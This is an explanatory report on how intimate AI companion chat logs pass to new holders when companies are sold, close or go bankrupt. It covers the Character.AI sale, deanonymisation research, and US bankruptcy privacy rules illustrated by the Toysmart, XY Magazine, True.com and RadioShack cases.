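# What happens to intimate AI conversation logs when companies are sold or fail

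## What a chat log contains and how it can change hands

A chat log is the record of a person's conversations with an AI system, together with the account details and metadata (times, places and devices of use) that the company running the chatbot links to it. The company normally keeps the log on its own servers. Some of the most revealing logs come from companion chatbots, which offer friendship, romance or something close to therapy.

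A chat log usually survives when the company holding it is bought, shuts down or goes bankrupt. For 25 years, American law on this subject developed around customer lists of names, addresses and purchase histories. On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies, the company behind the companion platform Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Its proposed sale includes the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them in the names of minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

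### What the company stores

That dispute has produced the fullest public list of what a single log contains. Each chat is linked to the user's profile and to metadata that includes the IP address, which identifies an internet connection and its rough location. Users whom Character.AI flagged also have risk scores. The conversations include explicit sexual exchanges, and talks with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The Illinois Attorney General is a party to the dispute over the sale, but independent evidence supports part of the list. In *Ex Machina*, Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues (2026) ran six companion apps on a test device and intercepted their traffic. Character.AI's conversations were stored on the company's servers, and the data returned with them included a city, a postal code, a time zone and map coordinates.

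Other apps store different data. Replika kept a table of facts about the user alongside the conversations. Mozilla's *Replika*, a product review, also lists photos, videos, voice messages, birthdays and payment information. Linky.AI recorded how often and at what hours each person used the app, and computed an engagement score. Two other apps, which shared a back end, logged up to 41 behavioural measures per user. In an early survey of eleven romantic chatbots, Mozilla found that CrushOn.AI's privacy policy allowed it to collect information about sexual health, prescribed medication and gender-affirming care.

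The quantity of messages matters too. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released the logs of ten consenting users of a companion app, after rewriting every message to hide who wrote it. The longest log contained 12,627 messages over 115 days. Most were far shorter, and the two heaviest users accounted for 73% of all the messages, so a companion app's database will hold many short logs and some very long ones.

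Companies also store conclusions that their systems draw about people. ChatGPT has a "memory" feature that saves short notes for use in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of these notes from users who had donated their data. ChatGPT had written 96% of them without an explicit request. About half (52%) held psychological information, such as a fear of failure over career decisions, and 35% of the 80 participants had health information in their notes. These percentages are rough because a language model did the labelling, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on the legal categories of personal data. Still, a buyer may receive a written profile of a user along with the raw text. If the seller withholds the profile, the buyer can make a new one from the logs. When Behnam and colleagues gave AI systems the full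 logs and asked for a profile of each person, the systems recovered much of the reference profile and also added traits that the person had never revealed.

Pressing "delete" may not remove much of a user's chat log. Comeaux and colleagues found that clearing a conversation in Linky.AI started a new one under a new number and left the old text in the database on the device. When they deleted messages from Character.AI, its servers stopped returning them, but the researchers could not check the company's backups.

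### How a log differs from a customer list

Deleting customers' names from a shop's purchase records before selling them doesn't fully anonymize the records. It works much worse on chat logs, because people identify themselves through what they talk about.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well current AI can identify people from what they write. They collected 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what each person had written. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 a person. The researchers acknowledge that people who publish their LinkedIn page are easier to find than most. The agent also tried to identify 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic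 had released in redacted form, and by the researchers' own judgement it found 9.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether masking helps prevent identification. They generated 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people, so they knew each subject's identity. After they masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of transcripts that had been identifiable, at least one AI model still identified the subject in 85.3% of them. These subjects, too, had public profiles. In 1,250 real interviews, the researchers could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%.

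That last number is probably the fairest guide to how well a stranger with a search engine could identify ordinary users, though none of these studies tested companion logs, which can run for months and cover many subjects. A corporate buyer is better placed, since it may already have a customer database to match against the logs. In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts against a fixed pool of LinkedIn profiles and recovered 45.1% of the true pairs, with about one error in every hundred matches. A promise to sell chats "without names" therefore deserves little weight unless it also limits what the buyer may do with the text. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of six chatbot developers' policies, similarly says that removing names and phone numbers from training data helps, but the context of a conversation can still identify a person.

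A log also describes people who never opened an account. Replika's table of the data it collected, in a copy at civile.it (2023), had a row for people the user mentions in chat. The data could include their names, their relation to the user and a "Face Recognition fingerprint" for identifying them in pictures. A mother or ex-boyfriend mentioned this way has not agreed to any policy, and will not receive a notice sent to account holders about a sale.

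Finally, a leaked conversation can't be replaced the way a bank replaces a leaked card number. A confession or a diagnosis stays true, or at least stays attached to the person. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), an analysis of romantic platforms' policies, adds that training a model on such material can't be undone, and argues for separate rules on intimate data partly for that reason. Users seem to reach a similar view on their own. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) found that people worry more about privacy as they come to see their chats as a record of a relationship.

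### Who can read the chats before any sale

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (June 2026) followed four people who had built small companion or roleplay sites. Noé Campo runs Seewa AI, which then had nearly 400 users, from a flat in Paris. The site told users that "All conversations are encrypted" and that their chats stayed between them and their companions. Both claims were false. Campo could open every conversation, and he read them to study how users became attached. Users had also uploaded photos, about a third of which the site's software had tagged as "intimate". Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter alone, wrote that he had seen many of its users' logs and that most were romantic or sexual roleplay. A third developer, Rudolf Fancsiki, and his wife read the flagged content on his app together.

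The sample is small and limited to four developers who were willing to talk, but their accounts show that "private" on such a site can mean only that other users cannot see the chat. A buyer who takes over a site like Seewa AI also gets the same back-office screen.

Copies may also exist outside the company. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) tested 20 chatbots and found that some sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that website owners use to study visitors' behaviour. The privacy policies of three of the chatbots listed other recipients but not Clarity. A condition that binds the buyer of the database does not affect these copies.

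### Four routes to a new holder

| Route | What changes hands | Who holds the log afterwards | Does a judge see the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share sale | The company itself | The same company, under new owners | Normally no |
| Asset sale | Chosen property, such as an app and its database | The buyer, a different legal person | Normally no |
| Bankruptcy sale | Property of the bankrupt company | The buyer | Yes, and the judge can refuse |
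| Closure | Perhaps nothing | The old company, until it deletes or sells the log | Only if a court oversees the winding-up |

In a share sale, the log stays with the company, which remains the same legal person with the same contracts and the same duties to its users. Only control of the company changes, and the new owners can then rewrite the privacy policy, subject to any legal limits on changing the rules for data already collected.

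An asset sale breaks that continuity. The buyer takes the assets it wants and leaves the rest, including debts. It becomes a successor, meaning a company that takes over another's business or data. Whether it also takes on the seller's promises depends on the sale contract and the applicable law. Users often can't tell which kind of sale took place. Luong sold OpenCharacter, which he says now has 100,000 users, to a buyer that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism could describe only as "undisclosed".

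A bankruptcy sale is an asset sale that needs a judge's approval. Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company deal with its debts under court supervision, and section 363 lets it sell property. Section 363 sales attract buyers because the judge can order that they take the property "free and clear" of most claims against the old owner. In exchange, the deal becomes public. Creditors, regulators and states can object, and in some cases an independent consumer privacy ombudsman advises the judge on how the sale would affect customers. Of the four routes, only bankruptcy guarantees that someone with the power to block the sale will review its terms.

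Closure is the least visible way for chat logs to change hands. When a service shuts down, its database stays on the company's own machines or rented servers until somebody deletes it or stops paying the bill. The owners may later sell the database by itself, when they no longer have an app through which to tell users.

### The privacy policy and its transfer clause

Whether any of these routes breaks a promise depends first on the company's privacy policy, its public statement of what it does with personal data. In the United States, courts have disagreed about whether this policy is also a contract with the user. Its legal force comes mostly from consumer-protection law, which lets the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice. European law requires companies to give such a notice, but the notice alone does not make a use of data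 lawful.

Some of the promises are strong, such as the one in Replika's *Privacy Policy* never to use or disclose conversations for marketing or advertising. But most policies also contain a business-transfer clause, which lets the company pass user data to a buyer in a merger, sale or bankruptcy. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, had found such a clause on 290 of the 352 platforms it tracked, according to its May 2026 record, *Business Transfer Disclosure*.

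OpenAI's clause is typical, and ConductAtlas' *Business Transaction Data Transfer* has a copy dated 10 March 2026. It covers bankruptcy as well as "strategic transactions". OpenAI may disclose personal data "in the diligence process", when a possible buyer inspects the business, so a bidder who never completes the purchase might still see some of it. Character.AI's clause also covers negotiations. OpenAI may also transfer the data to a successor "along with other assets", and that sentence sets no limit on what the successor does next. The clause used by Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, does address later use. According to ConductAtlas' *Acquirer Company Data Transfer*, a buyer of Replicate's "assets or stock", which covers both an asset sale and a share sale, may use personal information for purposes similar to those in the existing policy.

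A clause like this does not itself transfer any data. Companies include it so that a later sale will not contradict their own policy. It also lets them tell a regulator or judge that users were warned. One of the points in dispute over Character.AI is how convincing that answer is when the same policy also says the company does not sell personal information.

### Why a failing company looks for a buyer

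When a company can no longer pay its debts, its creditors' interests come before its shareholders'. In a Chapter 11 case, the managers usually stay in place and have a legal duty to preserve and increase the value of the company's assets for its creditors. If little is left besides the software, the brand and the database, deleting the database may reduce the amount creditors are repaid. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported on 2 December that Character.AI's lead bidder had set the opening price at $10 million. Most users are not creditors, because a creditor needs a right to payment and a person who chatted for free has no refund to claim. A subscriber may be owed a few unused months, and someone suing over an injury has a claim, though the company will probably contest it. Users' expectation that the company will keep their secrets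 has no obvious price, so it is rarely counted among the debts.

In 2005, after an online toy shop tried to sell its customer list, Congress put conditions on the sale of customer data in bankruptcy. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", in remarks carried by EPIC's *AI Weekly* in November 2026. Her description is about right on the incentive but overstates what the law allows.

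## Toysmart and the bankruptcy rules on selling customer data

Toysmart.com was an online toy shop in Waltham, Massachusetts, 60% owned by a subsidiary of the Walt Disney Company. It began selling around the start of 1999 and closed in May 2000. It then tried to sell its customer database, which it had promised never to share. Congress wrote the current bankruptcy rules on customer data largely in response.

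### The promise and the auction

From September 1999, Toysmart's privacy policy stated that personal information such as names, addresses, billing details and shopping preferences "is never shared with a third party", and that people who registered could "rest assured" of this. Neither statement made an exception for a sale of the company. Toysmart also held family profiles, which included children's names and birthdates.

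Toysmart stopped trading at midnight on 19 May 2000 and three days later asked for bids on its remaining assets. According to the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief*, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed that July, buyers could bid for the whole business or for single items, including the customer lists, the warehouse equipment and the domain name. Toysmart offered the lists "on either an exclusive or non-exclusive basis", so it was prepared to sell copies to several buyers.

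On 9 June, Toysmart's creditors petitioned to force it into bankruptcy, and the company agreed two weeks later. By then TRUSTe, a non-profit that certified websites' privacy policies and had licensed Toysmart to show its seal, had alerted the government. The FTC sued on 10 July after a unanimous vote by its five commissioners.

The FTC based its case on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Toysmart had said it would never sell customer data and had then offered it for sale, which made the statement false. Under this theory, the FTC didn't need to prove that a sale had been completed.

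### The terms of July 2000

The two sides settled on 21 July. As the FTC described the terms, Toysmart could sell the customer list only as part of a package with the entire website, and only to a "qualified buyer", meaning a company in a related market that expressly agreed to be Toysmart's successor for the customer information. The settlement documents called the market "family commerce".

The buyer would have to follow Toysmart's privacy policy. If it wanted to use the existing data in a new way, it would first have to notify customers and get their opt-in consent. If the bankruptcy court did not approve a sale to a qualified buyer or a reorganisation plan within a year, Toysmart would have to destroy the data.

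The FTC added a charge that Toysmart had collected names, email addresses and ages from children under 13 without telling parents or getting their consent, in breach of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The Act's rules had been in force for only four weeks when the shop closed, and this was the first complaint the FTC had filed under the Act. Toysmart had to delete this data immediately and could not sell it even to a qualified buyer.

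The settlement required consent for new uses of the data but not for the transfer itself. Customers would not have been notified before the sale or given a chance to exclude their records.

### The commissioners' disagreement

The commissioners approved these terms by three votes to two. Three commissioners published their reasons and disagreed about whether a company that takes over a business is a "third party" to its customers.

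*Statement of Commissioner Mozelle W. Thompson* argued that the settlement was consistent with Toysmart's promise. The data could go only to a company that took Toysmart's place, followed its policy and sold to the same market, so customers would keep the rights they had agreed to when they handed over their details. Thompson also wrote that Toysmart had built its database by making a "covenant" with its customers, and that business failure did not cancel it.

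In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle in Toysmart.com, Inc*, Swindle argued that "'never' really means never", and that another company was a third party whatever it agreed to do afterwards. He pointed out that the FTC had asked the court in its own complaint to declare a transfer to any third party unlawful, and was now agreeing to one. He accepted that the settlement was much better than the sale that would probably have happened without it. In a footnote, he added that he would not have objected if Toysmart had first obtained its customers' consent.

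Anthony, the other dissenter, was less concerned with the word "never". In *Statement of Commissioner Sheila F. Anthony*, she objected that requiring a similar buyer was not "an adequate proxy" for customers' privacy interests. Customers might find a rival toy seller as unwelcome as any other company. She wanted customers to have notice and a choice before anyone else received their information.

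Swindle's reading fits the wording better. Toysmart's promise was about who would receive the data, and a different toy seller is a different recipient even if it behaves in the same way. Thompson's reading works only if the promise was about how the data would be used. Toysmart's delivery practice gives that reading some support. Warren Agin, a Boston lawyer who chaired an American Bar Association subcommittee on electronic transactions in bankruptcy, noted that Toysmart routinely gave customers' addresses to United Parcel Service to deliver their orders. Nobody thought this broke the promise. But the courier needed the addresses to do a job for Toysmart, whereas a buyer takes the database for its own business.

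Thompson also agreed with much of what the dissenters wanted. He wrote that many customers might not have given the same information to the company that ended up with it, and he urged any buyer to voluntarily offer an opt-out. So three of the five commissioners favoured giving customers a choice about the transfer, but the settlement didn't require one.

This argument matters more for a chat log than for a record of toy orders. A buyer can follow the old policy exactly and still have new employees who can read the conversations. Their access may be most of the harm to someone who told a chatbot about an affair.

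### How the list was destroyed

The settlement needed approval from the bankruptcy judge, Carol Kenner, and its terms never governed an actual sale. State attorneys general objected that the terms were too weak. Pamela Kogut, an assistant attorney general of Massachusetts, wanted customers to be notified and to opt in before any transfer. She added in the E-Commerce Times' *Toysmart Will Not Sell Customer Names... For Now* that the database held browsing histories as well as names and addresses, and that people reasonably expect such information to stay private even if nobody has promised it. Her argument about expected privacy applies more strongly to chat logs, because it depends on what the record contains and would hold even if the privacy policy were weak.

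Within about a week of the settlement, Toysmart asked to remove the database from the assets for sale. Kenner agreed and said she had been inclined to refuse the sale anyway. In August she postponed any ruling until a buyer acceptable to the creditors came forward.

Disney's subsidiary, Buena Vista Internet Group, had offered $50,000 that summer to have the data destroyed, but the creditors held out for more. ClickZ's *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case* reported in January 2001 that an unnamed company had since offered over $100,000 for the data. The creditors took Disney's $50,000 anyway. The FTC had pledged to revive its lawsuit if they sold to a third party, and more than 40 attorneys general were ready to follow. Christopher Panos, the creditors' lawyer, said that such information "gets stale" and that a long court fight would not bring in much more money.

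Disney paid 20 cents for each of the roughly 250,000 customers on the list, a total equal to 0.2% of the approximately $25 million that creditors claimed to be owed. *FTC vs. Toysmart* (Bronski, Chen and colleagues, 2001) reported that Kenner approved the deal on condition that Disney never received the list. Toysmart's lawyers would keep it until the creditors' claims were settled and then destroy it. Toysmart would also have to confirm the destruction to the court in an affidavit, according to Out-Law, a legal news service.

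Toysmart's customers were therefore protected, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Its rich majority owner wanted the bad publicity to end, and the customer list was worth too little to justify a lawsuit. If the unnamed company had offered $5 million, the creditors would have had good reason to go to court, and Kenner would have had to decide whether "never" was binding, a question the settlement left unresolved.

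### What Congress enacted in 2005

Senator Patrick Leahy complained that failed companies could sell their customer databases in bankruptcy "without any privacy considerations". According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the Leahy-Hatch Amendment to the Senate's 2001 bankruptcy bill was meant to address this, and most of it survived in the Bankruptcy Abuse Prevention and Consumer Protection Act of 2005. The Act amended the Bankruptcy Code to limit certain sales of customer data (section 363(b)(1)), create the consumer privacy ombudsman (section 332), and define "personally identifiable information" (section 101(41A)).

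Congress set up a procedure in the Act but did not copy the FTC's Toysmart terms into it. The new provisions don't mention a qualified buyer, opt-in consent or a deadline for destroying data. These terms have mostly returned as recommendations within the procedure. *The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy* (2019) describes them as the continuing template for sales that breach a company's policy.

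Section 363(b)(1) starts from a general power. After notice and a hearing, a trustee may sell a bankrupt company's property outside the ordinary course of business. In most Chapter 11 cases the company's own managers exercise this power. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, the special limit on customer data applies if three things are true:

1. The company disclosed a privacy policy to an individual when it offered a product or service.
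2. That policy prohibits the transfer of personally identifiable information to persons who are not affiliated with the company.
3. The policy is in effect on the day the bankruptcy case begins.

These conditions leave several ways around the limit. A company that replaces its policy a week before filing no longer has the old one "in effect", although consumer-protection law may stop it from applying the new policy to old data. Under the Code, anyone who holds 20% or more of the company's voting shares is an affiliate, so if a policy forbids transfers only to outsiders, a large investor might be able to buy the data without breaching it. The limit also covers only sales outside the ordinary course of business, so a chatbot company that regularly licensed its users' chats before bankruptcy could argue that another licence needs no hearing.

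If all three conditions are met, the company may sell the data under paragraph (A) if the sale is consistent with the policy. Otherwise, under paragraph (B), it may sell the data only after an ombudsman has been appointed and the judge has approved the sale at a hearing. The judge must consider the facts and conditions of the sale and find that "no showing was made" that it would violate applicable law outside the Bankruptcy Code, such as a consumer-protection statute.

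That wording leaves it to objectors to show that the sale is unlawful, rather than requiring the seller to prove that it is lawful. If no regulator appears, the judge may have no evidence or argument that the sale breaks the law. Jimerson Birr's *Data Sales Under Section 363* (2026), a law firm's guide, summarises the test as a determination that the sale "would not violate" applicable law, which sounds stricter than the statute is. The guide is right that the section does not ban data sales outright.

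Toysmart would have met all three conditions, and the section would not necessarily have stopped its sale. Under Thompson's argument, the company could even have avoided an ombudsman. If a successor that keeps the old policy is not a third party, the sale is consistent with the policy and paragraph (A) allows it.

### What the ombudsman does

When paragraph (B) requires a hearing, the judge must order the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, to appoint one ombudsman. Section 332, the U.S. Code's *Consumer privacy ombudsman* (2020), requires the appointment at least seven days before the hearing. The ombudsman must be "disinterested", which rules out the company's creditors, shareholders and recent employees, among others.

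The ombudsman may speak at the hearing and must give the judge information about the proposed sale. The statute suggests four subjects:

- the company's privacy policy;
- the privacy that consumers might lose or gain;
- other costs or benefits to consumers;
- alternatives that would reduce the harm.

The last of these lets an ombudsman propose protections for chat logs, such as excluding dormant accounts from the sale or deleting conversations before the transfer. But the ombudsman can only advise, and the judge may ignore the report. The ombudsman's fees also come out of the money available to creditors, so creditors have a reason to prefer a case without one.

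Seven days is also very little time to examine a database of millions of conversations. *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes many ombudsmen's reports as summaries of privacy law with the Toysmart terms attached. The ombudsman for Chrysler in 2009 had to work within a bankruptcy that lasted 42 days. About a month later, the same person submitted a report on General Motors that repeated parts of the Chrysler report.

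Bradley's *Privacy Theater in the Bankruptcy Courts* (2023) collected every case from 2005 to 2020 in which an ombudsman filed a written report on a sale of private data. He concluded that the system mainly reassures the public and adds little protection, though he accepted that ombudsmen sometimes help. Among other changes, he proposed shifting the burden described above, so that those seeking the sale would have to show that it complies with the law.

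### Which parts of a chat log the rules cover

These rules apply only to "personally identifiable information", which section 101(41A) of the Bankruptcy Code defines in two parts. Part (A) lists six details that a person gives the company to obtain a product or service for personal, family or household use: a first name or initial with a last name, a home address, an electronic address such as an email address, a telephone number dedicated to reaching the person at home, a Social Security number, and a credit card number.

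Part (B) adds further information, but only if it is "identified in connection with" at least one of those six details. It covers birth dates, birthplaces, the numbers of birth or adoption certificates, and any other information about an identified individual that, if disclosed, "will result in contacting or identifying" that person.

Suppose a user called Dana joins Harbour, an invented companion app. She signs up with her email address, mobile number and birth date, and tells the chatbot only her first name. In one message, she names the small town where she is the only night vet and writes that her husband doesn't know about Chris. In another, she writes that she has stopped taking her medication and thinks about dying. Harbour then goes bankrupt. The table shows how the definition applies to each part of her log.

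| Part of Dana's log | Personally identifiable information? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Yes | Part (A) lists it |
| Birth date | Yes | Part (B) lists it, and Harbour links it to her email address |
| First name alone | Not under part (A) | The list requires a last name too |
| Mobile number | Probably | It isn't tied to her home, but it allows contact and is linked to her email address |
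| IP address | Unclear | It may be an "electronic address", but her device supplied it automatically |
| Message about her job and town | Probably | It would identify her, and is linked to her email address |
| Message about medication and dying | Doubtful | The words alone would not identify her or allow contact |

The last row is the most troubling because the message Dana would least want a stranger to read has the weakest claim to protection. A lawyer for the users could argue that the log should be treated as one record, since Dana's email address is attached to every message and anyone who receives the log learns who wrote it. This reading suits the purpose of the law, but the text better fits a narrower one, in which a court examines each piece of information separately. If a link to an email address were enough to bring any information within the definition, Congress would not have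 needed to end the catch-all with the requirement that disclosure lead to contact or identification.

The choice between these readings may not matter much in an ordinary sale of the whole app. The buyer will want the email addresses so that users can keep logging in, and selling those addresses is enough to make the section apply. Once an ombudsman is appointed, section 332 does not prevent them from discussing the conversations in a report too.

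The definition matters more if Harbour sells only the text, perhaps to a company that trains AI models. Harbour could delete the email addresses, phone numbers and other listed details, including any that users had typed into their chats. The remaining text would have no link to an item in part (A), so part (B) would not apply to it either. Even the message about the night vet would fall outside the definition, although anyone in that town would know who wrote it. Wen and Li's masking experiments suggest that an AI model could often identify her too, at least if she had a public profile. Harbour would still need court approval for a sale outside its ordinary business, but section 363(b)(1) would not require an ombudsman.

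The definition also fits people like Chris badly. Part (A) covers details that individuals provide about themselves, and Chris provided none. If Dana had typed Chris's full name, it could count only as "other information" under part (B), and a court might well decide that part (B) was not meant to cover people who were not customers.

### Policies that permit the transfer

Now suppose that Harbour sells the whole app, with every email address attached. What happens next depends on its privacy policy.

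If the policy states that Harbour will never share personal information with anyone, Dana's case resembles Toysmart's. The policy prohibits the transfer, so Harbour needs an ombudsman and a hearing unless the judge accepts an argument like Thompson's. A state attorney general can appear and argue that the sale would be a deceptive practice under state law. The judge may still approve the sale, but someone independent will have examined how it affects users.

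If the policy has a business-transfer clause that covers bankruptcy, Harbour can argue that the policy does not prohibit this transfer, so the special limit never applies. It can also argue that the sale is consistent with the policy and so is allowed under paragraph (A). Under either argument, the sale does not require an ombudsman, even though the logs are just as intimate and Dana may never have read the clause.

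Companies that made stronger promises therefore face closer scrutiny under the law. A company can avoid this scrutiny by adding a sentence to its policy that allows data transfers, years before it gets into trouble, and most of the platforms that ConductAtlas tracked have such a sentence. The others did not necessarily promise never to transfer data, and a policy that doesn't mention transfers may not count as prohibiting them. Congress designed the rules for companies like Toysmart, which promised never to share customer data, but few companies now make that promise.

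The judge keeps control over the sale even if the privacy policy has a business-transfer clause. The general requirement of notice and a hearing still applies, and the judge may ask for an ombudsman even when the statute doesn't require one. In 2022, the cryptocurrency lender Celsius Network planned to sell the financial data of about 600,000 customers and argued that the sale would comply with its privacy policy. The judge ordered the appointment of an ombudsman anyway, because he thought a neutral third party would be helpful given the amount of data.

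*Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* treats the resulting 86-page report as a model. The report repeated the Toysmart terms, but also recommended leaving certain inactive accounts out of the sale and requiring the buyer to meet industry security standards. Bradley found that ombudsman appointments without a clear breach of a privacy policy happen in only a small minority of data sales. They require a willing judge and usually a request. According to the law firm White and Williams, when the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, it too argued that its policy made an ombudsman unnecessary, and agreed to one only after Texas and other states pressed for it.

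## XY Magazine, True.com and RadioShack

In 2005 Congress decided who should advise a judge on a sale of customer data, but it left the terms of the sale to the judge, the regulators and the parties. Those terms varied widely in three bankruptcies between 2010 and 2015. The publisher of XY Magazine had to destroy the profiles of young gay readers. True.com, a dating site, could not pass on its members' details without asking them. RadioShack, an electronics chain, got permission to sell up to 67 million customer files.

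### XY Magazine

XY was an American magazine for young gay men that ran from 1996 to 2007. The magazine's website, which included a dating service, closed in 2009. Its average reader in 2001 was 18. Many readers kept their sexuality private, and some were minors living with their parents, so XY mailed each copy in plain black plastic with no title on the label.

In February 2010 the publisher, Peter Ian Cummings, filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells the debtor's property to pay creditors. According to the FTC, the data at stake included the names and street addresses of about 100,000 magazine subscribers, photographs and articles from about 3,000 readers, and the profiles, photos and addresses of between 500,000 and a million former website members. Two former business partners, Peter Larson and Martin Shmagin, argued that the data already belonged to them and said they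 wanted to restart the magazine or the website. Cummings opposed them. He told the court that a privacy breach would be a "ticking time bomb", according to MediaPost's *After FTC Weighs In, Judge Allows Subscriber Data Collected By Now Bankrupt*.

On 1 July 2010 David Vladeck, director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote to the two partners. His letter gave the bureau's view and did not bind the commissioners. He relied mainly on a sentence from XY.com's sign-up page, "We never give your info to anybody", and on similar promises to magazine subscribers. XY had also told people who filled in dating profiles that it would keep the information secret.

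Vladeck applied the reasoning of the Toysmart complaint: XY had made an absolute promise, so a sale or transfer to a new owner could be deceptive. He added that it could also be "unfair", which is a separate ground under section 5 of the FTC Act. A recipient who knew about the promise might also act unfairly just by accepting the data, so under Vladeck's theory a buyer could be liable as well as the seller, whereas the FTC had sued only the seller in Toysmart.

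Vladeck then explained why the Toysmart conditions might not be enough. Larson and Shmagin looked like ideal buyers under those conditions, since they wanted to publish the same magazine for the same readers. But he argued that even the existing owner might break the law by using the list again, because former readers had heard nothing from XY for years and did not expect to hear from it again. They also could no longer change their addresses online, because the website had closed. If a teenager had subscribed from his parents' house and since moved out, a letter announcing the relaunch would go to his parents and might tell them that he was gay. Email carried a similar risk, because providers often reassign abandoned addresses to other people.

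This objection is stronger than the one about the word "never". The Toysmart conditions assume that data stays safe if a similar company uses it for a similar purpose. Vladeck showed that the same mailing from the same magazine could become harmful because the readers' lives had changed. He asked the partners to destroy the data as soon as possible.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, agreed and argued that such old data had little commercial value to weigh against the harm. The parties settled in August, and Judge Michael Kaplan ordered the data destroyed by shredding, erasing or otherwise making it unreadable. Hofmann (2010) reported in *Publisher, Former Partners Agree to Destroy Personal Information About Gay Customers* that, as an exception, Cummings could briefly keep enough information to verify people who had ordered back issues, but could not use it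 to contact them.

Because the parties agreed, Kaplan never had to decide whether Vladeck was right. The limit in the Bankruptcy Code might not have helped the readers. Unlike the FTC Act, it applies only if a privacy policy is in effect on the day the case begins, and XY.com had closed the year before.

Sensitive data doesn't usually stop a sale. In *Privacy for Sale*, Bradley examined ombudsmen's reports from 141 bankruptcies and found that sensitive information, mostly health or financial data, was part of the proposed transfer in 52 of them (37%). In most of the other cases, the company had never collected such information or was going to delete it.

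### True.com

True.com had far more members than XY and was still operating when its owner tried to sell it. The owner, True Beginnings of Plano, Texas, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in 2012. It had records of 43 million members, more than two million of them in Texas. The records included dates of birth, passwords, credit card numbers and dating profiles, according to Winston & Strawn's *Online Dating Service Decides Not to Buy Customer Database* (2013). IAPP's *Dating Site Backs Off Purchase of Rival's Database* also lists criminal and divorce histories. PlentyOfFish, a Canadian dating site, agreed to pay $700,000, or about 1.6 cents per member.

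Greg Abbott, the Texas attorney general, objected to the sale of True.com's member data on 16 October 2013. True.com had told people when they signed up that it would not transfer their personal information without their consent, but its privacy policy had a business-transfer clause that treated members' data as an asset a buyer of the company could acquire. Abbott argued that the clause was ambiguous and deceptive and that True.com should keep its sign-up promise. He did not oppose the sale of the company's other assets, Courthouse News reported.

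The dispute was largely about whether True.com could transfer the data of members who did not respond. True.com planned to email its members and transfer the data of everyone who did not opt out. Abbott wanted it to transfer only the data of members who actively agreed.

PlentyOfFish withdrew on 23 October, two days before the hearing. It wrote to the court that the transfer did not "appear to be legal, valid and effective". Inside Privacy's *Texas AG Objections to Transfer of Personal Data Demonstrate Significance of Privacy* quotes a blog post in which PlentyOfFish's founder, Markus Frind, asked who "in their right mind" would buy a dating site with 43 million members and no access to them.

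Frind evidently expected few members to agree, and he was probably right, because most people ignore such notices. Bradley found opt-out figures for only four bankruptcies, in which between 0.5% and 1.8% of the customers notified had opted out. A buyer therefore gets nearly the whole database if silence counts as consent. It may get very little if customers have to opt in, but this is an inference, because Bradley's figures don't cover opt-in requests.

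Abbott and True Beginnings settled in December. The settlement barred the company from releasing members' private information to a third party without their informed consent, Legal Newsline reported. The company also had to set up a security programme and keep its privacy policy accurate. Global Dating Insights' *Texas AG Greg Abbott Secures Deal for True.com Members* (2013) adds that the company had to send the attorney general statements showing that it had complied.

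True.com matters for chatbot companies because the sale failed even though its policy had a business-transfer clause. Some ombudsmen in Bradley's collection reasoned much as Abbott did, sometimes recommending limits on a sale that the policy seemed to permit because the clause was hard to notice or contradicted the general impression the company gave customers. But no judge ruled on Abbott's argument, and it depended on a separate promise at sign-up. A company that had made no such promise would have a better defence.

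### RadioShack

RadioShack filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in February 2015 with records of about 117 million customers, which Carlton Fields calculated was equal to 37% of the US population. For at least eleven years, the company had promised on its website not to sell or rent personal information "to anyone at any time". Signs in its shops read "We pride ourselves on not selling our private mailing list". The law firm ZwillGen pointed out that the policy had no business-transfer clause.

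General Wireless, an affiliate of the hedge fund Standard General, bought more than 1,700 of RadioShack's shops in March, but the sale did not include the customer data. In May, it won a second auction for the RadioShack name and the data with a bid of $26.2 million.

#### The regulators' conditions

Jessica Rich, Vladeck's successor at the FTC, wrote to the ombudsman on 16 May. She thought the sale could be deceptive or unfair, but that the bureau's concerns "would be greatly diminished" if it followed the Toysmart model. RadioShack would sell the data only with other assets, and only to a similar business. The buyer would have to keep RadioShack's promises and get customers' affirmative consent before making material changes to them. Alternatively, RadioShack could ask customers for consent before the transfer and delete the data of everyone who did not give it. The dissenting commissioners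 in Toysmart had wanted customers to have this kind of choice, but Rich made it optional, and a company trying to raise money had little reason to offer it.

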